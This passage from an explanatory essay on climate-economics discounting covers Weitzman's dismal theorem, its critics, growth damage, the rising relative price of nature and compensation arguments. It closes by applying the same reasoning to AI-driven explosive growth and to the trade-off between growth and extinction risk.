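Here g is average growth and s is its standard deviation, which measures how widely growth varies. The new term lowers r because people value extra consumption most in the futures where they are poor. The effect is usually tiny. If δ, g and s are each 2 percent and η is 2, r falls only from 6 percent to 5.9 percent.

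That calculation assumes that s is known. In practice, people have to estimate it from limited experience, which doesn't include a planet that has warmed by 6 or 10°C. A forecast that accounts for this uncertainty averages over all the values s might have. The averaged distribution looks much like the original in the middle, but it is fat-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely.

With η = 2, an extra unit of consumption becomes 100 times as valuable each time consumption falls tenfold. Under the normal distribution, each further tenfold fall is less likely than the one before, by a factor that keeps growing. Once that factor passes 100, the worst outcomes add less and less to the average value of an extra unit, so the average is finite. Under Weitzman's fat-tailed distribution, the factor shrinks towards one. Far enough into the tail, a further tenfold fall is nearly as likely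 as the one before but still makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable, so the average is infinite. More data thins the tail, but no finite amount of data makes the average finite.

Weitzman did not think people should give up everything to prevent climate change. He kept the present value of a sure unit of future consumption finite by putting a floor under consumption, which he derived from what a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. Economists do a similar calculation for individuals: if a worker will accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $1,000, the "value of a statistical life" is $10 million. Weitzman put this figure at very roughly 100 years of consumption. With η = 2, that implies a floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption. But the end of civilisation is worse than one death, and if avoiding it is worth 1,000 years of consumption per person, the floor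 drops to 0.1 percent. Under the dismal theorem, as the value of avoiding that outcome rises, the present value of a sure unit of future consumption rises without limit.

### What Nordhaus and Pindyck objected to

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The first is that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. His 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives the example of an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If the condition held, we should pay that amount however small the chance of a collision, even one in a trillion trillion. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

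The second condition is a very fat tail. Suppose the probability of being left with a fraction c of today's consumption shrinks in proportion to cᵏ as c approaches zero. The expected value of an extra unit is then infinite only if η is at least k + 1. To estimate k, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1 percent of cases, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. He took k to be about 3, so η would have to be at least 4, which is higher than most economists think plausible.

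This is useful evidence about how often national economies collapse, but weaker evidence about the whole world, because people in a ruined country can trade with their neighbours, receive aid or leave. Some of Nordhaus's estimates of k were also closer to 2.3, and the most extreme falls in his sample all came from Liberia.

Nordhaus also doubted Weitzman's temperature estimates. Weitzman had guessed that doubling greenhouse gases would have a 5 percent chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1 percent chance of causing more than 20°C. He averaged the upper ends of 22 published estimates, then added the effect of carbon escaping from soils and the seabed. Nordhaus objected that averaging this way exaggerates the extremes if the studies contain independent evidence. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answered that most of the studies were rival models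 rather than repeated measurements, and that even a 2 percent chance of 10°C was alarming.

Later research has moved towards Nordhaus's view. In 2021 the IPCC put the chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause more than 5°C of warming at about 5 percent or less, whereas the studies Weitzman averaged had given about a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C. But the IPCC's figure leaves out some of the slow releases of carbon that worried Weitzman.

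Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, raised the simpler objection that an extra unit of consumption may be extremely valuable to someone close to starvation, but not infinitely valuable. Any upper limit on that value removes the infinity. He also showed that, with such a limit, a thin-tailed forecast can justify more spending on the climate than a fat-tailed one, because it may assign a higher probability to moderately bad outcomes.

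His example has no growth, no pure time preference and an η of 2. Warming of T degrees leaves people with 1/(1 + T) of their consumption. Both forecasts give roughly a 10 percent chance of warming above 4.5°C, but the chance of exceeding 10°C is 4 percent in the fat-tailed forecast and less than 1 percent in the thin-tailed one. The table combines this example with Weitzman's formula for the floor.

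| What avoiding the end of civilisation is worth | Floor on consumption | Value of an extra unit, thin tail | Value of an extra unit, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years of consumption | 9% of today's | 13 | 13 |
| 100 years | 1% | 13 | 63 |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 13 | 298 |

The damages are unrealistically severe, since 1°C of warming halves consumption, so the 13 is not a realistic estimate. But the comparison is fair to both men. The two rows differ only in a number that nobody knows how to measure. The shape of the tail makes no difference in the top row, as Pindyck argued, but it makes a 23-fold difference in the bottom row.

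This was the main point of Weitzman's 2011 reply. He called infinity a "side show". Critics could remove it in many ways, but the answer would then depend on which way they chose. To show how large the answer might be, he assumed that a statistical life is worth 200 years' income, that there is a 5 percent chance of warming above 10°C, and that this much warming would mean the death of humanity. On these assumptions, people should be willing to give up about ten years' income to avoid the risk. He admitted that this calculation had serious flaws.

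By then Nordhaus had concluded, in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis should apply. He and Weitzman were closer than their argument suggests, since Weitzman still wanted economists to weigh costs and benefits, but with less confidence in the results. Pindyck thought that a small but significant chance of catastrophe could justify costly insurance even without a fat tail, if the insurance prevented enough harm to be worth its price.

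Nordhaus pointed out a more basic limitation of the theorem, which is that it does not include policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their size would have no bearing on what we should spend. Anyone using the theorem to argue against waiting therefore has to show that early action makes ruin less likely, and that later action would not reduce the risk just as well.

### Whether learning cuts off the tail

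*Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (Kelly and Tan, 2013) reports that Nordhaus expected severe climate change to become evident within about 50 years, early enough to change course. Weitzman doubted this because the climate responds so slowly. If carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the concentration would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, unless people removed the gas from the air.

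Kelly and Tan tested the disagreement in a model similar to DICE. A planner starts with a fat-tailed belief about how sensitive the climate is and revises it each year using new temperatures. The planner needs 50 to 100 years to learn the exact sensitivity, but only about 17 years on average to rule out the most extreme values, because each year of moderate warming is evidence against them.

Without learning about climate sensitivity, its fat tail makes it best to emit 38 percent less at first than if the sensitivity were known. Learning halves that reduction to 19 percent, so some extra caution is still best.

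In the model, if doubling greenhouse gases really causes 5°C of warming, the planner brings emissions close to the right level within 14 years, and must then keep them slightly lower than otherwise for decades to make up for the early excess. This late correction is manageable if damage rises smoothly with temperature, but it would not save an ice sheet that had tipped in the meantime.

### When damage slows growth

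Premise 1 could also fail without a sudden catastrophe, if warming slows economic growth. If a storm destroys 5 percent of one year's output and the economy recovers, people a century later hardly notice. If warming reduces output by 5 percent every year, they are 5 percent poorer than they would have been. But if warming lowers the growth rate by half a percentage point, the loss is about 0.5 percent in the first year, passes 5 percent after about ten years and keeps growing.

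The table assumes growth of 2 percent a year and shows how many times as rich people would be as they are today. The last column uses η = 2 and δ = 0.

| Damage | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Value today of an extra unit in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 7.2 | 52 | 1/52 |
| 5% of output every year | 2.6 | 6.9 | 50 | 1/47 |
| Growth of 1.5% instead of 2% | 2.1 | 4.4 | 20 | 1/20 |

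Slower growth therefore strengthens the case for early action, because people lose more and each unit they lose counts for more when they are poorer. Even so, people in the last row are more than four times as rich as people today. Premise 1 becomes false only if damage removes nearly all growth, but much less damage can weaken growth discounting.

Warming might slow growth by destroying roads and machines faster than people replace them, or by diverting money from research to repairs. The DICE model largely rules this out because productivity in it rises at a fixed rate. In 2014, Elisabeth Moyer and colleagues changed the model so that some of the damage reduced productivity. They found that even a modest effect on productivity could raise the social cost of carbon by orders of magnitude.

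Simon Dietz and Nicholas Stern made similar changes in 2015, letting warming damage either productivity or the stock of capital. They also assumed steeper damage at high temperatures and allowed for the chance of a very sensitive climate. They found that the best carbon price for 2015 was $32 to $103 per tonne of carbon dioxide, enough to keep expected warming to between about 1.5 and 2°C. They kept Nordhaus's discounting, so Stern's conclusion no longer depended on his own δ. But slower growth was only one of several pessimistic changes they made at once.

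Frances Moore and Delavane Diaz, also in 2015, used historical data, rather than an assumption, for the effect of warming on growth. In their version of DICE, warming cut average growth in poor regions from 3.2 to 2.6 percent a year, leaving income per person there about 40 percent lower in 2100. The social cost of carbon was about $220 a tonne, roughly six times the US government's figure, and the best policy kept warming below 2°C. At 2.6 percent a year, people in those regions would still become almost nine times as rich over 85 years.

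Assuming that warming slows economic growth does not always lead to such strong conclusions. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (2012), Pindyck also made this assumption, and found that limiting warming was generally worth less than 2 percent of consumption. The argument therefore depends on evidence about how much warming slows growth.

### What the evidence shows

Researchers study how heat affects the economy by comparing growth in hot and cool years. Suppose a country normally grows by 2 percent, and a hot year cuts this to 1 percent. If growth in the next, normal year is 3 percent, the country has caught up and heat affected only the level of output. If growth returns only to 2 percent, the lost output never comes back. A permanently hotter climate would then cut growth by one percentage point every year. These cases are hard to tell apart because wars, recessions and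 commodity prices also affect growth.

Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel (2015) studied 166 countries between 1960 and 2010. They found that economies did best at an average annual temperature of about 13°C and progressively worse at higher temperatures. Assuming the effect on growth lasts, they projected that high emissions would leave average world income about 23 percent lower in 2100 than it would be without warming.

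For premise 1, the results for individual countries matter more than the average. Burke and colleagues projected that 5 percent of countries would be poorer in 2100 than at the time of the study if underlying growth was rapid, and 43 percent if it was slow. The world can therefore become richer while many of the people most exposed to heat do not, and a discount rate based on average growth gives too little weight to their losses.

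Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton (2021) asked how far such projections depend on the choice of statistical model. They tested how well each of 800 versions predicted data they had held back. The tests did not show whether temperature affects growth or only the level of output. If it affects growth, the projections for world output in 2100 ranged from an 84 percent loss to a 359 percent gain. If it affects only the level, the projected loss was about 1 to 3 percent.

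Ishan Nath, Valerie Ramey and Peter Klenow argued in 2024 that hot years depress growth for several years but not forever, partly because countries keep adopting technology from one another. This plausible middle position led them to project losses three to five times as large as those from models in which heat affects only the level of output, but a quarter to half as large as those from models in which heat permanently affects growth.

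Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig reached far higher figures by studying global temperature instead of each country's temperature. A hot year worldwide brings more storms, droughts and heatwaves, which comparisons between countries may miss. Their 2024 working paper first estimated that each degree of warming cuts world output by 12 percent, and a later version raised the estimate to more than 20 percent. But the world has only one average temperature a year, so they had few independent observations, and other global events in the same years could distort the result. Even if they are right, people in 2100 would be nearly three times as rich as today after two more degrees of warming, provided underlying growth stays at 2 percent.

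The best-known recent estimate is no longer reliable. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz reported in *Nature* that past emissions and the economy's slowness to change had already committed the world to a 19 percent loss of income by about 2050, compared with a world without further climate change. A group of central banks used the work in its climate scenarios. Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Hsiang then found that the results depended heavily on faulty data from Uzbekistan. Leaving out that country cut the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions from 62 percent to 23 percent. Christof Schötz showed that the study had also understated its uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as too independent of one another.

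Kotz and colleagues corrected the data and changed their method. Their new central estimate for mid-century was 17 percent, but its likely range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. They agreed the changes were too large for an ordinary correction, and the paper was withdrawn in December 2025. The retraction shows how much a global projection can depend on a few bad numbers, which is a reason for caution about the other high estimates too, but it does not show that the damage is small.

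### Whether the damage comes when people are rich or poor

How much we should discount climate damage depends on average growth and on whether the damage is worst in futures where people are rich or in futures where they are poor.

Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, people are ten times as rich as today, and in the other they are no richer. One policy would save ten units of consumption only in the rich future, and another would save ten units only in the poor future. Both save five units on average, but with η = 2, the first is worth 0.05 units today and the second is worth 5. Growth discounting is right for the first policy, while the second works as insurance.

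Climate damage could plausibly be largest either when people are rich or when they are poor. Rapid growth may produce more emissions and leaves more property to damage, so the damage would be largest when people are rich. Weitzman noted that Nordhaus relied on this in arguing that a hotter world would also have more output to offset the harm. But if the climate turns out to be unusually sensitive, or warming severely slows growth, people will be poor because the damage is large.

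Dietz, Christian Gollier and Louise Kessler compared these effects in *The Climate Beta* (2018). The "beta" measures how the benefits of cutting emissions vary with consumption. It is 1 if the benefits rise by 1 percent when people are 1 percent richer, and negative if the benefits fall as people get richer. Dietz and colleagues found that the beta is close to 1 for about the next century, because uncertainty about technology outweighs uncertainty about the climate. In most of the futures they modelled, people with more to lose from warming were also richer.

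If this result is right, cutting emissions does not insure against being poor, and a fairly high discount rate is appropriate. But that does not make the cuts less worthwhile. In the example above, both policies saved the same amount on average, but when damage rises with income, the average saving is larger. Dietz and colleagues found that this more than made up for the heavier discounting.

Weitzman had suggested in 2007 that the link between climate damage and economic growth might be weaker. Progress in computing or medicine will do little to protect farmland, coasts and wild places, so the damage to them may not depend much on how fast the rest of the economy grows. He supposed that half of the damage moved with the economy, and discounted it at 7 percent, the return on risky investments. He discounted the other half at 1 percent, the return on safe ones. A £100 loss a century from now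 is worth 9 pence today at the first rate and about £37 at the second. The average is about £18, which corresponds to a single discount rate of 1.7 percent, close to Stern's 1.4 percent. If damage is only partly tied to growth, most of the discounting can therefore disappear, even without a catastrophe and with descendants as rich as Nordhaus expected.

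## Which losses later wealth can make good

Descendants could be as rich as Nordhaus expected and still find that money does not replace what they have lost. Premise 3 rules this out by treating a sum of money as a fair measure of any loss. Integrated assessment models make the same assumption. In *An Even Sterner Review*, Sterner and Persson (2008) point out that in Stern's PAGE, Nordhaus's DICE and Richard Tol's FUND, a dollar's worth of extra goods makes up for a dollar's worth of any kind of climate damage.

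The assumption is harmless for damage to things people can keep making. But growth produces more phones and restaurant meals without producing more coral reefs. If people end up with seven times as many goods and the same reefs, or fewer, they will probably give up more goods to keep a reef than people would today.

Sterner and Persson illustrate this with food. Agriculture makes up about 24 percent of world output, by the Stern Review's figure, so losing 1 percent of agricultural output might cost 0.24 percent of world output. Losing half of agricultural output would cost far more than 12 percent, because hungry people would bid up the price of the remaining food.

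### How fast the price of nature rises

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one good makes up for less of another. Suppose wellbeing depends on ordinary goods, C, and on natural goods, E, such as reefs and forests. In the usual model, σ is constant, and the amount of C that people would give up for one more unit of E is

price of E = k × (C/E)^(1/σ),

where k reflects how much people care about nature. Each 1 percent rise in C/E raises this price by about 1/σ percent, so

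growth of the price = (growth of C − growth of E) / σ.

If ordinary goods grow by 2 percent a year, nature stays the same and σ is 0.5, the price of nature rises by 4 percent a year. This offsets most of a 6 percent discount rate. Losing a piece of forest worth £100 at today's prices a century from now counts as a loss of about £15 today, instead of 29 pence. If nature is also shrinking by 1 percent a year, its price rises by 6 percent a year, and the delay does not reduce the value of the loss.

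In Weitzman's "trio of twos", growth discounting accounts for 4 percentage points of the 6% discount rate. If the amount of nature is fixed, its rising price relative to other goods cancels all 4 points and leaves only δ. This happens whenever η equals 1/σ, because an extra piece of forest then adds the same amount to people's wellbeing however many other goods they own.

The table shows the effect of other values of σ. It assumes that nature stays the same, that it provides 10 percent of the value of what people consume today, and that the discount rate for ordinary goods is 6 percent.

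| σ | Yearly rise in the price of nature | Nature's share of the value of consumption after a century | Value today of losing £100 of nature (at today's prices) in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 0% | 2% | £0.29 |
| 1.7 | 1.2% | 5% | £0.95 |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | £2.10 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 45% | £15 |
| 0.4 | 5% | 68% | £39 |

In a 2007 model by Michael Hoel and Thomas Sterner, one part of the economy grows while the natural part stays constant or declines. The natural part can make up a growing share of the economy's value even as it shrinks physically relative to the rest. Something similar happened to domestic service. Sterner and Persson note that people are far richer than a century or two ago, but no more of them employ maids, because maids' wages have risen about as fast as everyone else's.

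A forest's rising price does not by itself show that people should act now. If descendants can still save or restore the forest, they will have a stronger reason to do it and more money to spend. But if the deadline for saving it has passed, they may value the forest more than people do today and have no way to get it back.

### Stern's climate target with a high discount rate

Sterner and Persson added a natural good to DICE, with a σ of 0.5 and a 10 percent share of the value of consumption. They assumed that 2.5°C of warming would do as much harm through nature as through ordinary output, about 1 percent of GDP each. By a rough calculation, this means losing a tenth of what nature provides. They kept Nordhaus's older, higher rate of pure time preference, which started at 3 percent and fell slowly.

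When they treated nature and goods as perfect substitutes, the best policy let carbon dioxide pass 600 parts per million by the end of the century, and warming eventually exceeded 3.5°C. Lowering δ to Stern's 0.1 percent kept the concentration just under 450 parts per million and warming to about 2°C. When they restored the high δ and let the price of nature rise, the concentration again reached about 450 parts per million in 2100, and warming went slightly above 2°C before falling. Someone who rejects Stern's view of pure time preference could therefore still favor roughly his climate policy.

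With the high δ, the timing differed a little, as emissions cuts began more slowly than on Stern's path and later became deeper. This looks like Nordhaus's policy ramp but is much steeper.

The result depends on σ. When Sterner and Persson raised it to 1, the rising price made almost no difference, because DICE already sets the cost of a given amount of warming as a fixed share of output. The damage therefore grows as fast as the economy. At a σ of 1, nature's value grows at the same rate, so its share in the table stays at 10 percent. If σ is higher than 1, DICE overstates how much rich people would mind losing part of nature.

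The share matters too. When Sterner and Persson doubled it to 20 percent, emissions peaked ten years earlier and reached zero by 2075.

Eric Neumayer made a related criticism of the Stern Review in 2007. He thought it had missed an opportunity by arguing over the discount rate, when the better case for drastic emissions cuts was that climate change destroys irreplaceable natural capital. He was right to focus on whether natural capital can be replaced, but his argument does not show how much of nature is irreplaceable.

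Drupp and Hänsel (2021) found a smaller effect in *Relative Prices and Climate Policy*, which also used DICE and tried to base the price changes on the best available evidence. In their central case, the social cost of carbon rose by more than 50 percent, as it would if δ were 0.6 percentage points lower. Nordhaus's δ of 1.5 percent is 1.4 points higher than Stern's 0.1 percent, so on these figures rising prices are equivalent to less than half of the gap.

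### How replaceable people think nature is

Economists usually estimate σ indirectly, from surveys that ask people what they would pay for something like a cleaner river. In the standard model, if a 1 percent rise in income raises this payment by x percent, σ is 1/x. *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2025) uses 735 pairs of incomes and payments from 396 studies to estimate x at about 0.59, which makes σ about 1.7, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.2.

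This result favours the growth argument, since it suggests that ordinary goods are a fairly good substitute for nature. But the price of nature still rises. Drupp and colleagues estimate that ecosystem services shrank by about 1 percent a year between 1993 and 2016, while output per person grew by 1.8 percent a year. Dividing the difference of 2.8 percentage points by 1.7 gives a yearly price rise of about 1.7 percent.

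A more direct method gave a very different estimate. *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences* (2024) had almost 1,500 people choose between market goods and the benefits of forests. People differed widely, but the median σ was about 0.4. The two estimates lie on opposite sides of 1, so they imply opposite answers to whether richer people would mind a given loss of nature more or less than DICE assumes.

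The higher estimate may not apply to the worst climate losses. In the richest quarter of the 2025 sample, the payment rose by 1.91 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, which would make σ about 0.5. If that is right, nature will become harder to replace as the world gets richer. But the 1.91 figure is very imprecise, with an error range from below 1 to almost 3.

The surveys also give more information about small changes than about large ones. Where a study offered people several levels of protection, Drupp and colleagues used the smallest change from current conditions. People might accept a modest sum for a slightly smaller forest but refuse any sum for the loss of the last forest. Sterner and Persson expected σ to become very small as people approach the minimum they need, as with food. They also warned against averaging across natural goods, because those hardest to replace will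 come to matter most.

Governments mostly hold the value of ecosystems constant. In *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems*, Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues (2024) proposed, as a compromise, raising it in proportion to income, which corresponds to a σ of 1. At a 2 percent discount rate and 2 percent growth, a century of services from an unchanging ecosystem would then be worth 131 percent more than if the value were held constant. The Netherlands already raises such values by 1 percent a year, and the UK Treasury's low discount rate for health has a similar effect.

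Their proposal would greatly change how governments judge a dam or a nature reserve. But it doesn't further support Sterner and Persson's result, which disappears at exactly that value of σ.

### Growth as protection against the climate

Thomas Schelling, one of the first economists to write about climate change, thought that growth would make people less vulnerable to it. He warned against imagining the future climate striking poor countries as they are today. A family that lives by farming may lose everything in a drought, but if its grandchildren work in offices, the same drought may only raise their food bills a little. Richer countries also tend to have governments that can raise taxes and pay for irrigation, flood defences and hospitals.

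Schelling expected the share of income that people lose to a given amount of warming to fall as they get richer. Sterner and Persson expect it to rise, because nature becomes scarcer relative to goods. In DICE it stays the same. Tol ran a version of DICE in which each 1 percent of extra income cuts the share lost by about 0.36 percent. On that assumption, warming that would cost people 5 percent of their income today would cost people 7.2 times as rich about 2.5 percent of theirs.

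Tol reports that the social cost of carbon is $126 per tonne of carbon lower if vulnerability falls with income than if it stays constant, and $58 higher if vulnerability rises. These differences are about $34 and $16 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Ignoring Schelling could therefore cause an error about twice as large as ignoring Sterner and Persson. Tol also cites Delavane Diaz and Frances Moore's finding that the assumption about how vulnerability changes with income explains most of the difference between the estimates from DICE, FUND and PAGE.

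Cyclones and floods in Bangladesh used to kill hundreds of thousands of people at a time. Early warnings and storm shelters cut the death toll to hundreds, even though the population had grown. Across Africa, annual malaria deaths fell by half, and Tol credits bed nets with much of the decline. Warming will probably make storms, floods and malaria worse, but people are now much better protected against all of them.

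The shelters saved lives but not homes or fields, and floods still cause major material damage in Bangladesh. The country built the shelters while it was still poor, with foreign donors paying for much of the work. They are therefore good evidence that adaptation can work, but weaker evidence that growth has to come first.

Schelling then asked whether aid might help the victims of climate change more than cutting emissions would. He found it odd that rich countries gave so little to poor people in China while climate models treated future Chinese as "part of the family". Those descendants would probably be much better off than the Chinese people of his day, who therefore had the stronger claim to help. He suspected that people in Bangladesh would rather have immediate help than flood protection a century later.

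Tol and David Anthoff tested this idea and found that a dollar of aid reduced climate damage more than a dollar spent on cutting emissions in some countries, but not in all. Their model treated aid as a simple transfer of income, which leaves out shelters and bed nets and so is probably unfair to Schelling. It also assumed steady progress, which may be too generous. Donors backed a Great Green Wall to stop the desert spreading in Africa, but Tol says the money either disappeared or was spent on the wrong things.

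Schelling's argument works best for harm to people's health and livelihoods, which richer societies know how to reduce. It applies much less to a reef or a rainforest, because making people less dependent on such places does not preserve them. Even for health and livelihoods, the argument depends on growth reaching the people in danger. Schelling thought it would reach most of them, but average wealth gives little protection to those it does not reach.

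### Compensation that nobody pays

People sometimes defend delay by arguing that descendants will gain more from growth than they lose from climate change. In a 1992 essay, Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit objected, as Parfit had before, that being able to compensate people is not the same as compensating them.

Descendants in the earlier example get $727 only if people invest the whole $50 they would have spent on cutting emissions. If people invest only 15 percent of it, the actual saving rate that Dasgupta gave for the UK, and spend the rest, their descendants will have about $109 and still suffer the full damage from the extra tonne. The money may also go to the wrong people, since the savers' heirs are not necessarily the people whose land floods.

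Only the extra wealth that descendants inherit because emissions were not cut can count as compensation for climate damage. Defenders of growth can point out that descendants will inherit roads, medicines and scientific knowledge even if nobody sets up a fund for them, but they would inherit most of these even if emissions were cut. The amount of extra wealth depends on how much the cuts would have cost and how much of that saving people invest.

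The philosopher Simon Caney objected in 2008 that compensation may be the wrong way to think about climate harms. If climate change threatens people's lives, health or food supply, it violates their human rights, and they keep those rights however rich they become. A factory owner who poisons a wealthy neighbour does wrong even if the neighbour can easily afford a doctor.

Tol answers that poverty violates the human rights of those people's ancestors. That is a fair reply to anyone who would fund emissions cuts by taking money from the poor. It is weaker if rich countries pay with money they would otherwise have spent on themselves.

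Tarsney (2017) adds in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* that causing harm is different from failing to help. A country might have no duty to relieve a famine abroad, but it would still be wrong to cause one for its own profit. Making a thief return stolen goods is not redistribution in the ordinary sense, even if the thief is poorer than the victim. Tol doubts the distinction settles much, because rich countries also actively harm the poor, for example by keeping migrants out.

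Economists can accept rights without giving up discounting. Mintz-Woo defends the Ramsey rule partly by arguing that people can add limits based on justice to its recommendations. A government might first exclude policies that would expose people to certain harms, then use the rule to choose among the rest. It would still need to decide how much risk is acceptable, since almost every policy puts somebody at some risk.

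### The losses that growth discounting does not fit

Tarsney argues that growth discounting applies to the least worrying harms of climate change but not to the gravest. If warming only left rich people with somewhat fewer ordinary goods, he would call that an extraordinarily benign outcome. People worry about warming because it could cause disease and displacement, destroy ecosystems, kill people, or even end civilisation.

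He uses an example to show why a shorter life is not like a lower income. Suppose someone consumes $50,000 a year for 100 years and gets 100 units of wellbeing each year. Cutting their consumption to $40,000 a year might reduce this to 90 units, so they would lose 20 percent of their lifetime consumption but only 10 percent of their lifetime wellbeing. If they instead die at 80, they lose 20 percent of both. Extra consumption matters less to richer people, which limits the harm from a lower income but not from losing whole years of life.

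Tarsney notes that over the past century, people in rich countries went from spending almost nothing on protecting wilderness and species to spending billions of dollars a year, even though they also had far more entertainment available. This suggests that nature did not lose its value to them as they got richer. It does not prove that σ is below 1, because we would also expect spending to rise if σ were 1.7.

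Tarsney would report ordinary economic losses separately from lost nature, harm to the poor, deaths and the risk of catastrophe, instead of converting them all into discounted consumption, and let people weigh them openly. He would also ask explicitly how much future generations can demand of people today, instead of building the answer into a discount rate.

This would make the moral choices easier to see, but a government with a limited budget still has to choose between a sea wall and a hospital. Drupp, Hänsel and their colleagues warn that officials often treat something without a price as worthless. Letting the price of nature rise over time answers part of Tarsney's objection and keeps a single discount rate. It works less well for deaths, and hardly at all for the end of civilisation, which is too large a change to value using prices based on small changes.

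Tarsney also concedes that technologies produced by growth may offset some of the harm. Examples might include geoengineering or a vaccine against a disease that warming spreads. But the discount rate does not measure how soon such remedies will arrive or how well they will work.

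## The same argument applied to AI-driven growth

Some researchers expect artificial intelligence to make the economy grow far faster than any climate economist has assumed. They often call growth "explosive" when world output rises by 30 percent a year or more. Ten years of 30 percent growth would make people about 14 times as rich. With η = 2 and δ = 0, an extra unit of consumption would then be worth about 1/190 as much as one today, compared with 1/52 after a century of 2 percent growth.

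At 2 percent annual growth, people would need more than 130 years to become that rich. So if explosive growth is coming, money spent on AI safety now comes from people far poorer than those it protects. Precautions that slow AI down would also delay the wealth and any medical advances that come with it.

Faster growth also shortens the wait. The town in the valley waited 21 years for its income to rise by half, but at 30 percent growth it would wait about a year and a half. AI systems could do much of the safety research too, so waiting might make protection better as well as cheaper.

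The huge discount depends on the growth arriving. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of explosive growth over the next decade and growth otherwise stays at 2 percent. With η = 2, an extra unit of consumption in ten years is then worth, on average, about 0.47 of a unit today, and nearly all of that value comes from the case where growth stays at 2 percent. The 1/190 figure applies only if explosive growth is certain or if the loss happens only when that growth occurs.

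That second assumption is reasonable for many AI risks. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) points out that the futures in which AI raises living standards most also seem to be the most dangerous. If the loss is financial, it would fall on very rich people, so the heavy discount is right.

### Why some people expect explosive growth

In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tentatively estimated a 30 percent chance that economic growth would exceed 30 percent a year for at least ten years before 2100. A forum post that extends Jones's work, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, cites this estimate.

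More recent arguments start from the supply of research labour. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. This makes little difference while AI's share is small. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, total research effort would grow at close to AI's rate, fast enough to fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years.

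Suppose AI does 1 percent as much research as people do, and its contribution grows tenfold each year. Total research rises by 9 percent in the first year, 82 percent in the second and 450 percent in the third. Economic growth could therefore look fairly normal until shortly before it accelerated sharply.

Automation has gone furthest in AI research itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them and are on track to do most AI research and development within a few years. Preliminary evidence suggests this could compress years of progress into months.

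*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the condition under which AI progress keeps accelerating. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, the same chips can run more than twice as many automated researchers, and the next round of research goes faster. If efficiency less than doubles, each round adds less research effort than the next one needs, and progress slows.

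Faster research need not speed up growth in the whole economy, because tasks that AI cannot do may limit total output. If people still had to do a tenth of all work at today's speed, and nothing could replace that work, output could rise at most tenfold, even if everyone moved into those jobs. That is less than the 14-fold increase that ten years of explosive growth would bring.

Explosive growth has not appeared in national statistics so far. Jones puts American growth over the past 150 years at about 2 percent a year, and in 2026 rich economies were still growing at single-digit rates. This is weak evidence about future growth, which could stay modest until AI takes over most tasks. But premise 1, that descendants will be richer, is still a forecast if it assumes explosive growth.

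### Why growth discounting does not apply to survival

The philosopher Toby Ord answered the growth argument in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. ηg applies to money and things money easily buys, which do not include survival. If anything, richer people have more to lose by dying. Ord concluded that ηg should be zero for extinction, which leaves only δ.

Jones's figures let us check this. A typical American consumes about $40,000 a year, and estimates based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death put the value of a year of life at about six times that, or $240,000. In Jones's model with η = 2, someone 14 times as rich would value a year of life at about $53 million. That is about 220 times as many dollars, but each dollar is worth only 1/190 as much to the richer person. A year of life is therefore worth about 15 percent more to them, rather than 190 times less.

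Ord's reply defeats premise 3 for extinction, because no sum of money discounted at ηg is a fair measure of the loss. But it does not address premise 4. If rich descendants could still prevent their own extinction, they could pay for it with money they would hardly miss, and it might make sense to leave prevention to them.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones imagines a society that can switch on an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in each year it runs. The society decides in advance how long to run it. To keep the model simple, Jones has all the growth and danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever.

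Running the AI for one more year raises all later consumption by 10 percent. It also adds a 1 percent chance of losing every later year of life. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, the society should keep going until

v = yearly growth / yearly risk of extinction.

Here that ratio is 10 / 1, or 10. In the United States, v starts at about 6 and rises as people get richer, at a speed that depends on η. People must become 55 times as rich before v reaches 10 if η = 1, but only 57 percent richer if η = 2.

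| η | Years of running the AI | Consumption compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Under the same rule, at 30 percent growth, the society would run the AI for about 80 years with a 55 percent chance of extinction when η = 1, but for only five years with a 5 percent chance when η = 2. If growth is 10 percent and the yearly risk is 2 percent, the society should never switch the AI on at any of these values of η, because v is already above 5.

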